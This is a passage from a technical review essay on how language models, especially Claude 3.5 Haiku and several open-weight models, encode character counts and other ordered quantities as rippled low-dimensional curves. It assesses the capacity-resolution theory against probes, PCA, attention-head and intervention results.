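The trained model closest to the theory's assumptions is in *Bound by semanticity* (Nurisso, Fernando and colleagues, 2025). It is the ReLU autoencoder with ten hidden dimensions, trained on 50 points equally spaced on a circle or a line segment. Each point had its own entry in the input vector, so the input did not show which points were close. The network had to learn this by picking which of two points was nearer to a third, the probe. It picked each point with a probability proportional to ReLU(wᵢ·wₖ), where wᵢ is that point's vector and wₖ the probe's.

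The team also trained the same network, still with ten dimensions, just to reconstruct its input. The points then had only small, random-looking similarities to one another and formed no curve. A shortage of dimensions is therefore not enough to produce a curve, and the task also has to reward similar vectors for neighboring values.

In the version trained on distances, similarity fell roughly in a straight line as points on the circle moved apart. Beyond a certain distance the inner products became negative, and the ReLU turned them into zeros. This matches the first half of the predicted pattern, a peak followed by negative values. But the team did not describe the second rise that ringing requires.

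The ReLU may explain this. Gurnee and colleagues started from distant values with a similarity of exactly zero, but in this network a similarity of −0.3 works just as well, so raising it back to zero has no benefit. Wave codes can keep the similarity of distant values negative in exactly ten dimensions. A calculation shows that if the waves with one to five cycles have weights 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, the similarity is positive up to about 5.6 places on a circle of 50 points and negative everywhere beyond that. With equal weights, it would reach zero at about 4.2 places and then ring. Nurisso and colleagues measured similarity and accuracy, not the strength of each wave, so their results don't show whether the network used these weights.

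Networks with more hidden dimensions had less interference and distinguished points more accurately, as the capacity-resolution account predicts. The peak also narrowed as training went on, so its width depends partly on when training stops.

### More width, more values

Several other experiments changed the size of the network or the number of values, though mostly on tasks that differ from counting.

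*Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) reports how many principal components account for 95% of the variance in the number vectors learned by networks trained to multiply modulo n. Averaged over ten training runs, the number was 9.6 for n = 113, 10.9 for 143, 10.1 for 154 and 10.0 for 165, so going from 113 to 165 values added almost no dimensions. The strongest frequencies changed from run to run, so these networks have no general preference for slow waves. But multiplication modulo n gives no credit for a near miss, so the task doesn't reward the network for placing 42 close to 43. The number of dimensions may not stay as stable for counts, where being off by one is usually better than being off by fifty.

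Finding more frequencies in wider networks would not confirm the capacity-resolution account either, because the number of frequencies could rise even if capacity had nothing to do with it. *Symmetry without a manifold* (2026) describes networks in which each neuron settles on roughly one frequency, so wider networks contain more frequencies because more neurons make more random draws. Width alone accounted for 92% of the variation in the logarithm of the loss across all configurations, and the number of frequencies for only 59%. To avoid confusing the effects of capacity with those of extra neurons, researchers could widen only the layer that carries the number and hold the rest of the network fixed.

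The task can also matter more than the width. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) describes recurrent networks trained to predict three kinds of walk on a grid. These networks read a sequence one step at a time. One kind of walk led to a nearly two-dimensional dome and another to a three-dimensional bowl, whatever the network's type or depth. Only the third led to a shape that depended on the network's capacity. The running-maximum model of Hindupur and colleagues has a curved component beside its main axis, but it can't show how width affects the curve, because the team trained it only at a width of 128 dimensions for 1,000 numbers.

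| Predicted relation | Simulation or calculation | Trained small models |
|---|---|---|
| Few dimensions produce ringing | Both show it | Nurisso and colleagues found negative similarity but described no second rise |
| More dimensions produce faster ripples | The simulation shows more curvature | Months go from a circle to opposite pairs to separate axes |
| A narrower peak produces stronger ripples | Both show it | The 2023 model formed discrete units |
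| More dimensions allow finer resolution | Both agree | Nurisso and colleagues found it |
| First zero at N/(2K + 1), or N/(2K + 2) after centering | Calculation only | No measurement |
| More noise favors slower waves | Calculation only | No measurement |

The last two rows contain the most specific predictions, and a small experiment could test both. A network would receive a count and pass it through a layer of known width with noise of known size, and its loss would penalize large errors more than small ones. Researchers could then change the width, the noise and the number of counts one at a time and measure the strength of each wave. The readout should not have a ReLU that leaves negative similarity unpenalized, because results from the distance-judging network suggest that this alone can remove the ringing.

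## Does the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku match the predictions?

Gurnee and colleagues proposed the capacity-resolution account to explain the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anthropic trained the model for general use, so nobody decided in advance how many dimensions it should use to count characters. The count lies on a rippled curve in about six dimensions, and the curve shows ringing. It is harder to tell whether the curve's dimension, frequencies and resolution fit together as the theory predicts, partly because the study shows some of the relevant measurements only in plots.

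### Means, probes and features

The team took varied prose, removed the line breaks and inserted new ones at the last word boundary within a fixed width, using widths from 15 to 150 characters in steps of 5. By the third line, Haiku gave high probability to line breaks in the right places at every width. Each token's character count included its own characters.

The mean vectors for each character count come from the residual stream at layer 2. Six principal components account for 95% of their variance. The curve looks like a helix in the first three components and twists in a more complicated way in the next three.

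The team also trained 150 logistic probes on the residual stream after layer 1, which predict the character count with a root-mean-square error of 5 characters. Six components account for 82% of the variance of the probes' weight vectors. A single linear probe also predicts the count well (R² = 0.985), but a curved representation can produce such a score as easily as a straight one.

The third method was a crosscoder, a second network that learns to rewrite Haiku's activations as sums of a few vectors from a large dictionary. This dictionary had 10 million entries, called features, and ten of them responded to the character count. At most counts, two of the ten are active. On the word "called" in the aluminum example, one of the active features covered counts of about 35 to 55 and the other about 45 to 65. Adding up the ten features' vectors, each weighted by its activity, closely reproduces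 the whole curve, with slight kinks near the features.

Dictionaries of other sizes contained features with very similar ranges, but this doesn't mean that Haiku itself divides the count into ten units. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes the same kind of overlapping local detectors in Llama-3.1-8B, such as those for the days of the week, so dictionary methods may tend to split any curve into such detectors.

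Ringing appears in the cosines between value means, between probe weights and between the vectors of the ten features. All three describe the same curve, so they count as roughly one confirmation, but their agreement makes it unlikely that a quirk of one method produced the pattern.

### Counting the bands

Under the truncation argument, with 150 counts and six dimensions, the similarity between two counts should first reach zero when they are 19 to 21 characters apart and peak again at about 53. Gurnee and colleagues show the bands in heatmaps but don't state how far they lie from the diagonal, so this prediction, the most specific one, remains unchecked.

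The reported heatmap of probe responses has a bright diagonal and two faint bands on each side of it. The theory also predicts the number of bands. With equal weights on waves of 1 to K cycles around a circle, the formula for the truncated sum gives K − 1 bands on each side, so four dimensions give one band, six give two and eight give three. On an open line of 150 characters, five or six half-waves give two bands (apart from a faint spot in the corner of the heatmap), and seven give three. The two observed bands therefore fit a six-dimensional code whose fastest wave has a period of roughly 50 to 60 characters.

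This test is coarse, but the theory could have failed it. A six-dimensional curve would have had more bands if its waves were much faster, and might have had only one if they were slower.

The theory also predicts that the six components have similar variances. The study reports only their total variance, but the ringing gives a hint about how it is divided. If three waves have ¾, ½ and ¼ of the constant's weight, from slowest to fastest, the similarity has a small second peak, about 7% as high as the main one, but never falls below zero. Without the constant, the similarity turns negative and stays negative. Haiku's cosines turn negative and then positive again, so its faster waves are probably stronger than in this example.

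The team tested whether the curve consists of waves by comparing a Fourier decomposition with PCA. The Fourier components explained at most 10% less variance than the same number of principal components. The first six principal components explain 95% of the variance, so six Fourier components must explain at least about 85%.

That is a good fit, but it does little to distinguish between the explanations, since Karkada and colleagues derive similar waves from text statistics. A sharp cutoff after the sixth component would distinguish them better, but nobody has published the variance of each component in Haiku.

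### Sharper peaks and stronger ringing

With each layer, the central peaks in the similarity pattern get narrower and the secondary peaks get higher. The team found this by training separate probes after layers 0, 1, 2 and 3 and plotting the similarity of the probes for counts 30, 60, 90 and 120 to all the others.

The theory predicts that the peak sharpens and the ringing grows together when the number of dimensions is fixed. A network with spare dimensions can instead narrow the peak by adding faster waves with gradually smaller weights, which keeps the ringing down. The growth of the ringing is therefore more informative than the sharpening. To make full use of it, we would need to know that the curve's dimension stays about the same from layer 0 to layer 3, which the study doesn't report.

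Attention heads in the first two layers produce this sharpening. Five heads in layer 0 each write an output that lies almost along a single direction, and only their sum is curved. Heads in layer 1 read this first estimate and write outputs that are individually curved. The estimate's R² rises from 0.93 with the five layer-0 heads to 0.97 with 11 heads across both layers, which cuts the typical error by about a third.

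This mechanism suggests another reason for the curve's low dimension. Five outputs that each lie along one direction can't span more than five dimensions, whatever would be best for the later layers. Gurnee and colleagues argue in the opposite direction, that the network requires several heads because a well-resolved count requires a curved representation. Both could be true, but if the number of available heads limits the dimension, the curve has six dimensions partly because of how Haiku builds the count. Comparing models with different numbers of counting heads could help show whether it does.

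### Where the five-character error comes from

According to the capacity-resolution account, the curve's shape limits how precisely the model can read the count. An error of 5 characters could also arise earlier, while the model is computing the count.

The layer-0 heads estimate the character count roughly. One of them attends to the last line break for about four tokens, then spreads its attention over the preceding four to eight tokens. Once it no longer attends to the break, its output corresponds to a count of about 40, as if the line so far had eight tokens of five characters each. It then lowers the estimate if the tokens it attends to are short and raises it if they are long. Other heads do the same with different offsets. An estimate like this will often be off by a few characters.

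If most of the error comes from estimating the count, more ripples would not help much, because faster waves would encode a wrong number more precisely. The inaccurate estimate would then be enough to explain why there are no faster waves, without assuming a shortage of dimensions.

The model's counting errors also affect the measurement. If its own estimate at a true count of 42 varies around 42 with a standard deviation of 5, the value mean for 42 averages over a stretch of the curve, which shrinks fast waves more than slow ones. By calculation, a wave with one cycle in 150 characters would keep 96% of its variance, one with two cycles 84%, one with three 67%, and one with six only 21%. The value means could therefore make the cutoff look sharper than it is for single tokens, so six dimensions is best read as a lower limit for the model's code.

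In the particle simulation described earlier, Gurnee and colleagues chose the width of the attractive zone to match the probes' error and used six dimensions, the number they had found in Haiku. The simulation therefore can't predict the error or the number of dimensions. The width also matches the error only loosely, since six places in a loop of 100 points correspond to nine characters out of 150.

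### Dimension within one model

Haiku represents several other quantities on curves, which allows a comparison without changing models.

| Quantity | Range | Vectors analyzed | Components | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character count | 1 to 150 | value means at layer 2 | 6 | 95% |
| Character count | 1 to 150 | probe weights after layer 1 | 6 | 82% |
| Characters remaining in the line | below 40 | outputs of the heads that detect the line's end | 2 | 92% |
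| Length of a token | 1 to 14 | average token embeddings | 3 | 70% |

An embedding is the vector with which a token enters the network, before any layer has changed it.

Gurnee and colleagues explain the low dimension of the characters-remaining curve by its smaller range. Range alone can't explain the whole table, because token length has the smallest range and still requires more components than characters remaining. The gap would be wider if both used the same variance threshold, since three components capture only 70% of the variance for token length.

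Dividing the range by the resolution works better. A count up to 150 with an error of 5 has about 30 distinguishable steps. Characters remaining would have 8 steps if it had the same error, and token length would have 14 if the embeddings distinguished every length. All three then have between four and five steps per component.

This result is weak evidence for the rule, because only the first of the three errors is a measurement. The other two are guesses that happen to produce a neat ratio, and anyone who chooses the resolution after seeing the dimension can make the rule fit. Some of the components in the token embeddings may also reflect differences other than length. For example, long tokens are more often whole words. A fair test would measure the probe error for each quantity and use the same variance threshold throughout.

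Differences between models are also a problem for the rule. Sinii and Balagansky found that three components capture 94 to 98% of the variance over the same range of 150 characters in the stronger open models they tested.

Comparisons within Haiku are also confounded, because quantities with different ranges have different uses. Near the end of the network, the model has to decide whether the next word fits. At about 90% of the network's depth, the curves for characters remaining and for the length of the next token bend only moderately, and they lie in subspaces at right angles to each other. The team again attributes the moderate bending to the small range, here 1 to 15 characters. But the linear-readout account predicts the same thing, because the decision depends on which number is larger, and two nearly straight axes at right angles let a single flat boundary separate the cases. On real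 text, such a boundary separated tokens before a line break from other tokens with a score of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### How attention heads shift the curve

The model represents each earlier line's width at the line break that ends it, on a curve similar to the one for the character count. The team trained another 150 probes to read this width and compared them with the count probes.

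In the residual stream, the probe for count 42 is most similar to the probe for width 42. But the highest cosine between the two sets of probes is only about 0.25, so the curves lie mostly in different directions. Some attention heads, which the team calls boundary heads, align the two curves. After such a head applies its matrices, each count best matches a slightly larger width, with a cosine close to 1. The head therefore attends most strongly to the earlier line break when the current line is a few characters short of that width. A randomly chosen head in the same layer shows almost no pattern.

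Haiku has several boundary heads in the same layer, and they align the same two curves with different offsets. This suggests that a matrix can slide the curve along itself. If one matrix aligns count 42 with width 45 and another aligns it with width 55, switching from the first alignment to the second amounts to sliding the curve by ten characters with a matrix. One head alone would be weak evidence of this, because training could have built its offset into the width curve, so that 42 on one curve matched 50 on the other.

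This favors the Fourier version of the theory over one in which the curve just spreads its points as far apart as possible, because most curves that do that have no such matrix.

The argument has a gap, because a head need not use all six dimensions. It could ignore the directions in which the curve doesn't slide well and align only the rest, which would be compatible with a cosine near 1 after the head's matrices. A more direct test would be to fit one six-by-six matrix that maps each value's mean to the next value's mean, and report how much of the curve it reproduces.

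The different offsets also make the estimate more precise. A head whose response peaks at around 11 characters remaining gives similar outputs for 5 and for 17. The other heads' outputs change most in other ranges, so the sum is different for each value. Each head's output is almost one-dimensional, but the sum traces a two-dimensional curve with even spacing. After finding the first boundary head, the team predicted that there must be others and then found them.

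Ringing also gives a count some similarity to widths that are far too large or too small, which could cause errors here. But attention scores pass through a softmax, which exponentiates them and scales them to add up to 1, so a low secondary peak gets very little weight.

The arrangement also appears in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) studied three heads in its layer 18 that compare the current position with a target length, using random strings of 5 to 49 characters. For two heads, similarity was highest where position and length matched, while the third was skewed toward longer lengths. In all three, similarity fell with distance from the best match and then rose slightly again.

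All three heads share the same transformed vectors for the target length, so the skew must come from how each head transforms the current position. This is further evidence that a matrix can shift the curve. The check was done on a second model, but two of the three authors also worked on the Haiku study.

### Removing and replacing the count

The team also tested whether Haiku uses the count by intervening on it. In one experiment, they set the leading principal components of the value means to zero at a single early layer. As a control, they removed random subspaces of the same size. Removing the count's subspace greatly increased the model's loss when the next token was a line break and had little effect otherwise.

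A second experiment changed the count instead of deleting it. At the end of the aluminum example, where the true count is 42, the team subtracted the value mean for 42 and added the value mean for another count. They edited the last two tokens in three neighboring early layers, keeping the second-to-last token six characters behind the last. Haiku's prediction changed with the inserted count, and editing only the six-dimensional subspace was enough to change its line-breaking. Similar interventions worked for the two-dimensional curve of characters remaining.

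The team could also disturb the count by changing the text. Inserting "@@", which marks the start of a section in listings of code changes, drew the counting heads' attention away from the last line break. The model then no longer predicted the next line break, which originally had a probability of 0.79. Most of the 180 two-character strings the team tried had only moderate effects, and the few that badly disrupted the prediction mostly looked like code or delimiters.

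These results establish that the subspace matters for line breaks, but they provide less evidence about the ripples. The replacement moves the model from one point on the curve to another without changing the curve's shape. The ablation starts with the leading components, so it doesn't isolate what the later ones contribute. Removing the fast and slow waves separately would do that. The theory predicts that removing only the fastest waves would produce errors of a few characters, while removing only the slowest would make the model confuse counts that are far apart.

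### Receptive fields that widen

In the circular version of the theory, all counts are equivalent, so every count's peak has the same width. But in Haiku, features and probes respond over a wider range as the count rises. The two features active on "called" have centers about 10 characters apart, while ten features spread over 150 characters would be about 15 apart on average.

The circle also leaves out the ends of the line. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the start of the line acts as an anchor for the features, which would explain why dictionaries of different sizes have such similar ranges. An open line makes the similarity irregular near both ends, but that alone does not explain why the similarity would widen steadily from left to right.

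Three other explanations differ in how much widening they predict.

If the peaks widen because high counts are rarer, the cube-root rule from the theory section predicts their widths. In the team's test text, assuming equal amounts of text at every line width, a count of 30 is about 6.6 times as common as a count of 120, so the peak at 120 should be 1.9 times as wide as the peak at 30. However, the prediction for Haiku depends on the frequencies in its training text, which are not public.

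Counting errors could also add up. If the model's estimates of token length have small, independent errors, the typical error in the total grows with the square root of the count, so it would double between 30 and 120 characters.

Finally, the code could be logarithmic, so that equal ratios of counts are equally far apart. The width would then quadruple. In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) found roughly logarithmic spacing for written numbers, durations and distances in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Cacioli points to efficient coding, the principle that a limited system should give more precision to common values. In a sample of web text, the frequency of an integer was roughly proportional to its value to the power −0.77. But a character count never appears in the text, so it has no word frequency. Cacioli also found that the models compared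 durations and distances no better than chance, despite the logarithmic spacing.

Gurnee and colleagues plot the widening but don't fit a rate to it, so the choice among these remains open. The widening in the probes could also have a simpler cause, since the test text contains fewer tokens with high counts and classifiers trained on less data may respond less sharply. Having less data can't easily explain the same widening in the crosscoder's features.

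Widening also does not fit well with the boundary heads. A rotation that slides a curve along itself moves every point the same distance, so it adds a fixed number to every count only if neighboring counts are equally far apart everywhere on the curve. On a logarithmic curve, a fixed rotation would multiply the count instead. A head that responds at character 42 of a 50-character line, with 8 characters left, would respond at character 126 of a 150-character line, with 24 left. Haiku's curve is presumably somewhere between these two cases. The study reports each head's offset as an average over line widths. Plotting the offset against the width would show how far it departs from a constant and provide a separate measure of the widening.

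### What "optimal" means here

Gurnee and colleagues write that rippled curves "optimally trade off" capacity against the ability to tell values apart. They support this with results that use different definitions of "optimal", none of which is based on how well Haiku predicts text.

The truncated similarity matrix is mathematically optimal, but only for the ideal similarities and the squared-error measure that the researchers chose. Other reasonable aims lead to different frequencies, as the theory section showed.

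In the simulation, the points settle into an arrangement that small movements can't improve. The paper notes that they sometimes get stuck in a poor one and describes the baseball seam as only locally optimal. The comparison with PCA measures how much variance a set of directions captures, so it shows that the curve is close to a sum of waves, but not whether those waves are the best ones for breaking lines.

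To call the curve optimal for Haiku, one would also need to know how much the model's other predictions worsen when the count takes up one more dimension. The team notes that the count's subspace is active on most tokens, which makes it harder for other features to share it. This suggests that an extra dimension would make other predictions worse, but nobody has measured by how much.

The closest thing to a direct test was done on another model, Llama-3.1-8B. Todd and colleagues retrained it so that its count followed an ideal helix more closely, without scoring its predictions. The average error in placing line breaks fell from 13.5 to 7.3 characters, so the original network was not the best possible for its architecture. But when the team copied only the cleaner helix into the original model, the error fell only to 12.9 characters. Most of the improvement therefore came from changes outside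 the helix, and the result doesn't show that the original curve had the wrong shape. To settle the question for Haiku, researchers would need to replace its curve with others of the same dimension, retrain the layers that read it, and see whether line breaks get worse.

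## Do open-weight models show the same curve?

Other researchers can't check the measurements on Claude 3.5 Haiku because Anthropic hasn't released the model's weights. They can look for the same curve in open-weight models, which anyone can download. Several represent the character count on a smooth, helix-like curve, but it has about half as many dimensions as Haiku's. It is harder to say whether this difference comes from the models or the measurements.

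### Seven models at one line width

Sinii and Balagansky of T-Tech published the broadest comparison in February 2026. They ran seven models on their 1,000 web documents, wrapped at 150 characters. For each model, they fitted a linear probe at every layer, picked the layer with the highest R², and ran PCA on the value means there. Some models have tokens that combine a line break with other characters, so they counted any token containing a line break as correct at the end of a line.

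| Model | Best layer | Probe R² | Variance in components 1 to 3 | Line breaks predicted | Fitted period (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 11 | 0.868 | 93.9% | 77.9% | 155.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 0.852 | 95.3% | 62.5% | 154.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0.791 | 97.1% | – | 154.7 |
| Pythia-160m | 3 | 0.744 | 95.4% | 36.1% | – |
| Pythia-410m | 6 | 0.724 | 97.4% | 63.8% | – |
| Gemma-3-4B | 18 | 0.491 | 98.2% | 64–75% | – |
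| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.363 | 78.8% | 12–20% | 177.1 |

The accuracy ranges for Gemma-3-4B and GPT-2 cover their whole model families, and a dash marks a value that the study doesn't report.

It takes six components to capture 95% of the variance in Haiku's count. In Llama, three capture 97.1%, and three more add less than one percentage point. Gemma-2-9B is the only strong model with a clear fourth component, which raises the variance captured to 97.6%.

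GPT-2 is the only model without the helix. Its value means don't form a clean curve, and it is also the worst at wrapping lines. Even its largest version predicts only 19.7% of the line breaks, while the much smaller Pythia-410m predicts 63.8%. Sinii and Balagansky suspect that the training data matter more here than size.

Like Haiku, Llama and Gemma-2 also have features that each respond to a limited range of counts. The team found them with sparse autoencoders, a dictionary method similar to the crosscoder used on Haiku. One feature in Llama, for example, peaks near character 62. The 20 features that vary most with the count have peaks spread over almost the whole line, and together they closely reproduce the first five components of the curve.

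### Does a lower dimension go with poorer resolution?

On the capacity-resolution account, a curve with fewer dimensions should distinguish counts less finely, and the open models seem to fit this prediction. If counts are spread evenly from 1 to 150, the R² values of the three best open models correspond to typical errors of 16 to 20 characters, compared with about 5 for Haiku's linear probe.

But the gap is larger than the theory predicts. The length formula from the theory section predicts that a code with three equally strong half-waves should have about 1.8 times the error of a code with six, at the same noise level. The errors calculated from R² differ by a factor of three to four, so dimension could explain only part of the gap. The rest would have to come from a noisier count or from the probes.

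Among the open models other than GPT-2, the probe's R² falls as the first three components capture more of the variance, with only Llama and Pythia-160m out of order. The account predicts this trend, but six models from four families are weak evidence.

The R² of a linear probe is also a doubtful measure of resolution. Gemma-3-4B has an R² of only 0.491, yet the Gemma-3 models predict line breaks about as well as Qwen3-8B or better. Pythia-160m has a slightly higher R² than Pythia-410m but predicts far fewer breaks. In Llama, the probe is typically off by about 20 characters, but Todd and colleagues found that the model's line breaks are off by 7.6 characters on average at the same width. These are different kinds of error, but it would be surprising if Llama placed breaks that well with a count as rough as the probe's.

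Four differences in method could also make the open models' curves look simpler than Haiku's.

Picking the layer where a linear probe works best favors layers where the curve is closest to a straight line. Gurnee and colleagues analyzed layer 2 of Haiku, while the layers picked here range from 3 to 18.

The single line width is another problem. If every line is 150 characters wide, a token at character 42 always has 108 characters left. The mean for each count therefore also reflects the number of characters remaining, which Haiku represents separately. The Haiku study used 28 widths, so the two quantities varied independently.

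The start of the line may also distort the fit. Todd and colleagues probed the same layer of Llama but used only counts from 20 to 150, and their R² was 0.86, compared with 0.79. They also used different documents, so excluding the early counts may not explain the whole increase.

Finally, a few tokens with enormous vectors can distort the averages. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) describe these massive activations, in which a few entries of a token's vector exceed typical values by several orders of magnitude. If one token in a hundred at some count has a vector 1,000 times as long as the rest, it shifts the mean vector for that count by ten times the length of a typical vector. One principal component would then capture that shift, and the first three would capture more variance for reasons unrelated to counting.

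This problem probably affects some models more than others. The 95.3% for Qwen3-8B is probably unaffected, because Sinii and Balagansky measured the curve before the seventh layer, where Sun and colleagues found that massive activations begin. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that these activations appear in Gemma-2-9B only if the text begins with a special start marker, but in Gemma-3-4B even without one. The 98.2% for Gemma-3-4B, measured at layer 18, is therefore the least trustworthy figure in the table. It is also the most extreme point in the comparison between models, so the apparent link between dimension and resolution depends heavily on it.

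Qwen3-8B still needs only three components to reach 95%, so outliers alone can't explain the difference from Haiku. Running the Haiku procedure on an open model, with many widths and an early layer, would show how much of the difference remains.

### Is the period a property of the code or of the window?

The fitted period is about 155 characters in all three of the stronger models for which the study reports one. Every line was 150 characters long, which makes this agreement less impressive.

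To get the period, Sinii and Balagansky plotted the value means on the first two components, measured each point's angle around the center, and fitted a straight line to the angle against the count. The period is the number of characters over which the fitted angle changes by 360°. Todd and colleagues used the same method on Llama with their own documents, also wrapped at 150, and got a period of 154.8 characters.

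Llama's curve doesn't complete one turn. Its angle advances by an average of 1.94° per character, or 289° over 149 steps, which is about four-fifths of a circle. A steady wave with the fitted period of 155 characters would cover 346°. The line fit gives the higher figure because it puts the most weight on steps in the middle of the range, where the curve must turn faster than near the ends. The fit to GPT-2 is even less meaningful, since GPT-2's points move in the overall direction of rotation on only 58% of the steps.

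A curve without any 155-character wave can produce similar numbers. Suppose the two coordinates are cos(πv/150) and cos(2πv/150), a half-wave and a full wave over the line. PCA often returns such waves for data that vary smoothly, as a later section explains. Plotted against each other, they form an arch. The arch turns through 270° around the center, or 1.81° per character, and the line fit gives a period of about 170. The four models for which the study reports a rotation average between 1.76° and 1.94° per character. The arch doesn't fully describe Llama, where Todd and colleagues found the steadily rising part of the curve on the third component. But it shows that this method can return a period near the window's length for a curve that never repeats.

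Wrapping the same documents at 60, 100 and 150 characters would test whether the period changes with the line width, but fitting a new PCA at each width would give a misleading result. Suppose a model had a circular code with a fixed period of 155. At width 60, the value means would cover only 139° of the circle. A new PCA would move the center to the middle of that arc, and the angle measured from there would seem to change much faster from one value to the next. Calculation gives fitted periods of about 77, 120 and 153 at the three widths, so the period would seem to change with the width even though the code had not changed.

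To avoid this, researchers could keep the center and axes from width 150 and project the value means from the other widths onto them.

| If the truth is | Fitted period with a new PCA at widths 60, 100, 150 | Position of count 60 at width 60, on the fixed axes |
|---|---|---|
| a circle with a fixed period of 155 | 77, 120, 153 | same as count 60 at width 150 |
| a fixed arch that never repeats | shrinks with the window | same as count 60 at width 150 |
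| a curve that stretches to fit each line | 62, 103, 155 | same as count 150 at width 150 |

The fixed axes separate the last possibility from the other two. A useful control is to run the PCA on the same 150-character lines, but only on counts 1 to 60. If the fitted period drops, the analysis must be responsible, because the activations are the same.

Distinguishing a repeating code from an arch requires lines longer than 155 characters. Todd and colleagues fitted a helix with a period of 155 characters to individual tokens in Llama. It captured 69% of the variance for counts from 20 to 150 but only 18% for counts from 20 to 300, and the curve did not go around a second time. This is evidence against a wave that continues at 155 characters per turn. But the team had found the helix's three directions using only lines of 150 characters, so a second turn could lie in directions they didn't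 examine.

The same question arises for the ringing in Llama-3.1-70B. Dunefsky and colleagues saw similarity fall and rise again within a range of 45 characters, while the theory puts the first rebound in Haiku about 53 characters from the diagonal. The ripples in Llama-3.1-70B may really be closer together, but the team also subtracted the average over those 45 lengths before taking cosines, which makes the zero crossings depend on the range. The period and position of the bands in these models can't confirm a predicted frequency until someone varies the range.

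### Brackets, tables, indentation and numbers

If the trade-off is general, other ordered quantities should also lie on curves, and longer ranges should need more dimensions. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* looks at several such quantities in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B: bracket nesting depth, Python indentation depth, a token's row and column in a table, and a number's order of magnitude. The table gives the ranges across the three models.

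| Quantity | Number of values | Components for 90% of variance | Probe score on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indentation level | 6 | 2–3 | 94–95% accuracy |
| Table column | 9 | 1 | 98–100% accuracy |
| Order of magnitude | 9 | 4–5 | R² of 0.54–0.69 |
| Bracket depth | 11 | 1 | 53–57% accuracy |
| Table row | 15 | 1–4 | 75–82% accuracy |

The number of components does not rise with the number of values. Six indentation levels take more components than nine columns or eleven bracket depths. The paper suggests instead that the number of components depends on how the model obtains the quantity. Bracket depth and column number are supposedly available from the token itself and form a simple line. Rows and indentation require information from several positions, and a number's magnitude requires its meaning. The paper calls this explanation tentative because it rests on four tasks.

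Some of these results provide little evidence about curves. Bracket depth has one dominant component because depth 0 has a direction of its own, while the vectors for depths 2 to 10 are nearly identical. This fits the probe's poor accuracy on new brackets. The probe still scored at least 99% on its training data, which suggests that it had memorized links between particular bracket tokens and depths.

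Orders of magnitude are the clearest example of a quantity that doesn't form a clean curve. The first principal component captures only 40 to 62% of the variance, and the values don't appear in order in the PCA plot. Among the 20 dictionary features that vary most with magnitude, between 6 and 12 respond selectively to certain values, but none rises or falls steadily. A linear probe can still partly recover the magnitude, so a quantity can be readable without lying on an orderly curve.

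Table columns pose a more interesting problem for the theory, because a probe separates nine columns almost perfectly although one component captures over 90% of the variance. Either a nearly straight code is enough for nine values, or the small remaining components provide much of the resolution. Replacing the top three components with those of a token from another column cut the probe's accuracy from 86–94% to 11–21%, where chance is 11%. The column information is therefore concentrated in these three directions, but the experiment doesn't show how much the first contributes relative to the other two. It also doesn't show that the model uses these directions to write tables, because it tests only whether a probe can read the column.

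The paper also reports large differences between architectures. In Qwen3-4B, the share of variance explained by the first component for rows and indentation jumps to nearly 100% in the middle layers, while in the Gemma models it stays much lower. The paper interprets this jump as a collapse to a one-dimensional curve, but massive activations could also produce it. Qwen3-4B's first component also reaches 95% of the variance at some layer for orders of magnitude, which don't form an orderly curve. Sun and colleagues found that massive activations appear suddenly in the larger Qwen3 models.

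Outliers may also affect the paper's measure of how much attention heads rearrange a curve. This twist score is one minus the correlation between the distances among value means before a head's query matrix is applied and the same distances afterward. For indentation, the highest score is 0.80 in Qwen3-4B and at most 0.33 in Gemma. If a single outlier determines most of the original distances and the query matrix removes the outlier's direction, the score will be high without any useful rotation. Qwen3's heads keep indentation levels in order, as expected from a useful transformation, but they don't keep orders of magnitude in order. Repeating the analysis without the outlier tokens would show which of these differences between architectures are real.

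### Training the curve toward a helix

These studies describe curves without changing them. Todd and colleagues intervened on the curve in Llama-3.1-8B in two ways, first by deleting it and then by training the model to make it more regular.

Setting the top three components of Llama's curve to zero at layer 5 raised the average error at width 150 from 7.6 to 22.5 characters. Deleting three random directions had no effect. Llama therefore uses the subspace that contains the curve, as Haiku does.

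However, the team also defined a helix with three probes, one for a sine, one for a cosine and one for the count itself. Deleting those three directions had little effect on lines of up to 150 characters but increased the error on longer ones. So the directions from which researchers can read a helix are not necessarily the ones the model relies on most.

For the training experiment, the team froze the original weights and added small trainable adjustments to the first six layers. One version used ordinary fine-tuning, which rewards correct next-token predictions. The other used the helix training from the last section, which didn't use the model's predictions. It pulled the value means toward an ideal helix with a period of 155 and reduced the scatter of individual tokens around each mean. Both versions trained for 400 steps on the same documents, with line widths from 20 to 150, and the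 team tested them on widths up to 300.

Ordinary fine-tuning cut the average error from 13.5 characters to 4.6, while helix training cut it to 7.3. The gap between the two methods was largest when the model had processed only a few earlier lines. With five or more, their errors differed by at most about 0.4 characters.

Training on the count's representation alone is remarkably helpful. The team repeated the training with other targets to find out how much the helix shape contributes.

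| Training target | Average error (characters) |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 13.5 |
| Ideal helix, in the probe directions | 7.3 |
| The correct count, read by one linear probe | 7.9 |
| Circle without the rising coordinate | 8.2 |
| Evenly spaced straight line | 8.4 |
| The model's own curve, in the probe directions | 9.0 |
| The model's own curve, in its top three components | 9.6 |
| Ideal helix, in three random directions | 10.6 |
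| Ideal helix, in the model's top three components | 13.2 |

Training a single probe to output the correct count achieves about 90% of the helix's improvement. The helix improves the result by another 0.6 characters, so most of the benefit comes from making the count more accurate, regardless of the shape that represents it.

The two targets based on the model's own curve keep its shape but make it 20% larger and halve the scatter around it. In the probe directions, this change alone brings the error down to 9.0. That fits the idea that noise limits resolution, which is the part of the capacity-resolution account that doesn't depend on ripples.

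In the model's top three components, the ideal helix barely reduces the error, while the model's own curve reduces it to 9.6. The departures from a perfect helix may therefore be useful, or at least the later layers may have adapted to them. This result is hard to reconcile with the view that the departures are only errors in Llama's approximation of a helix.

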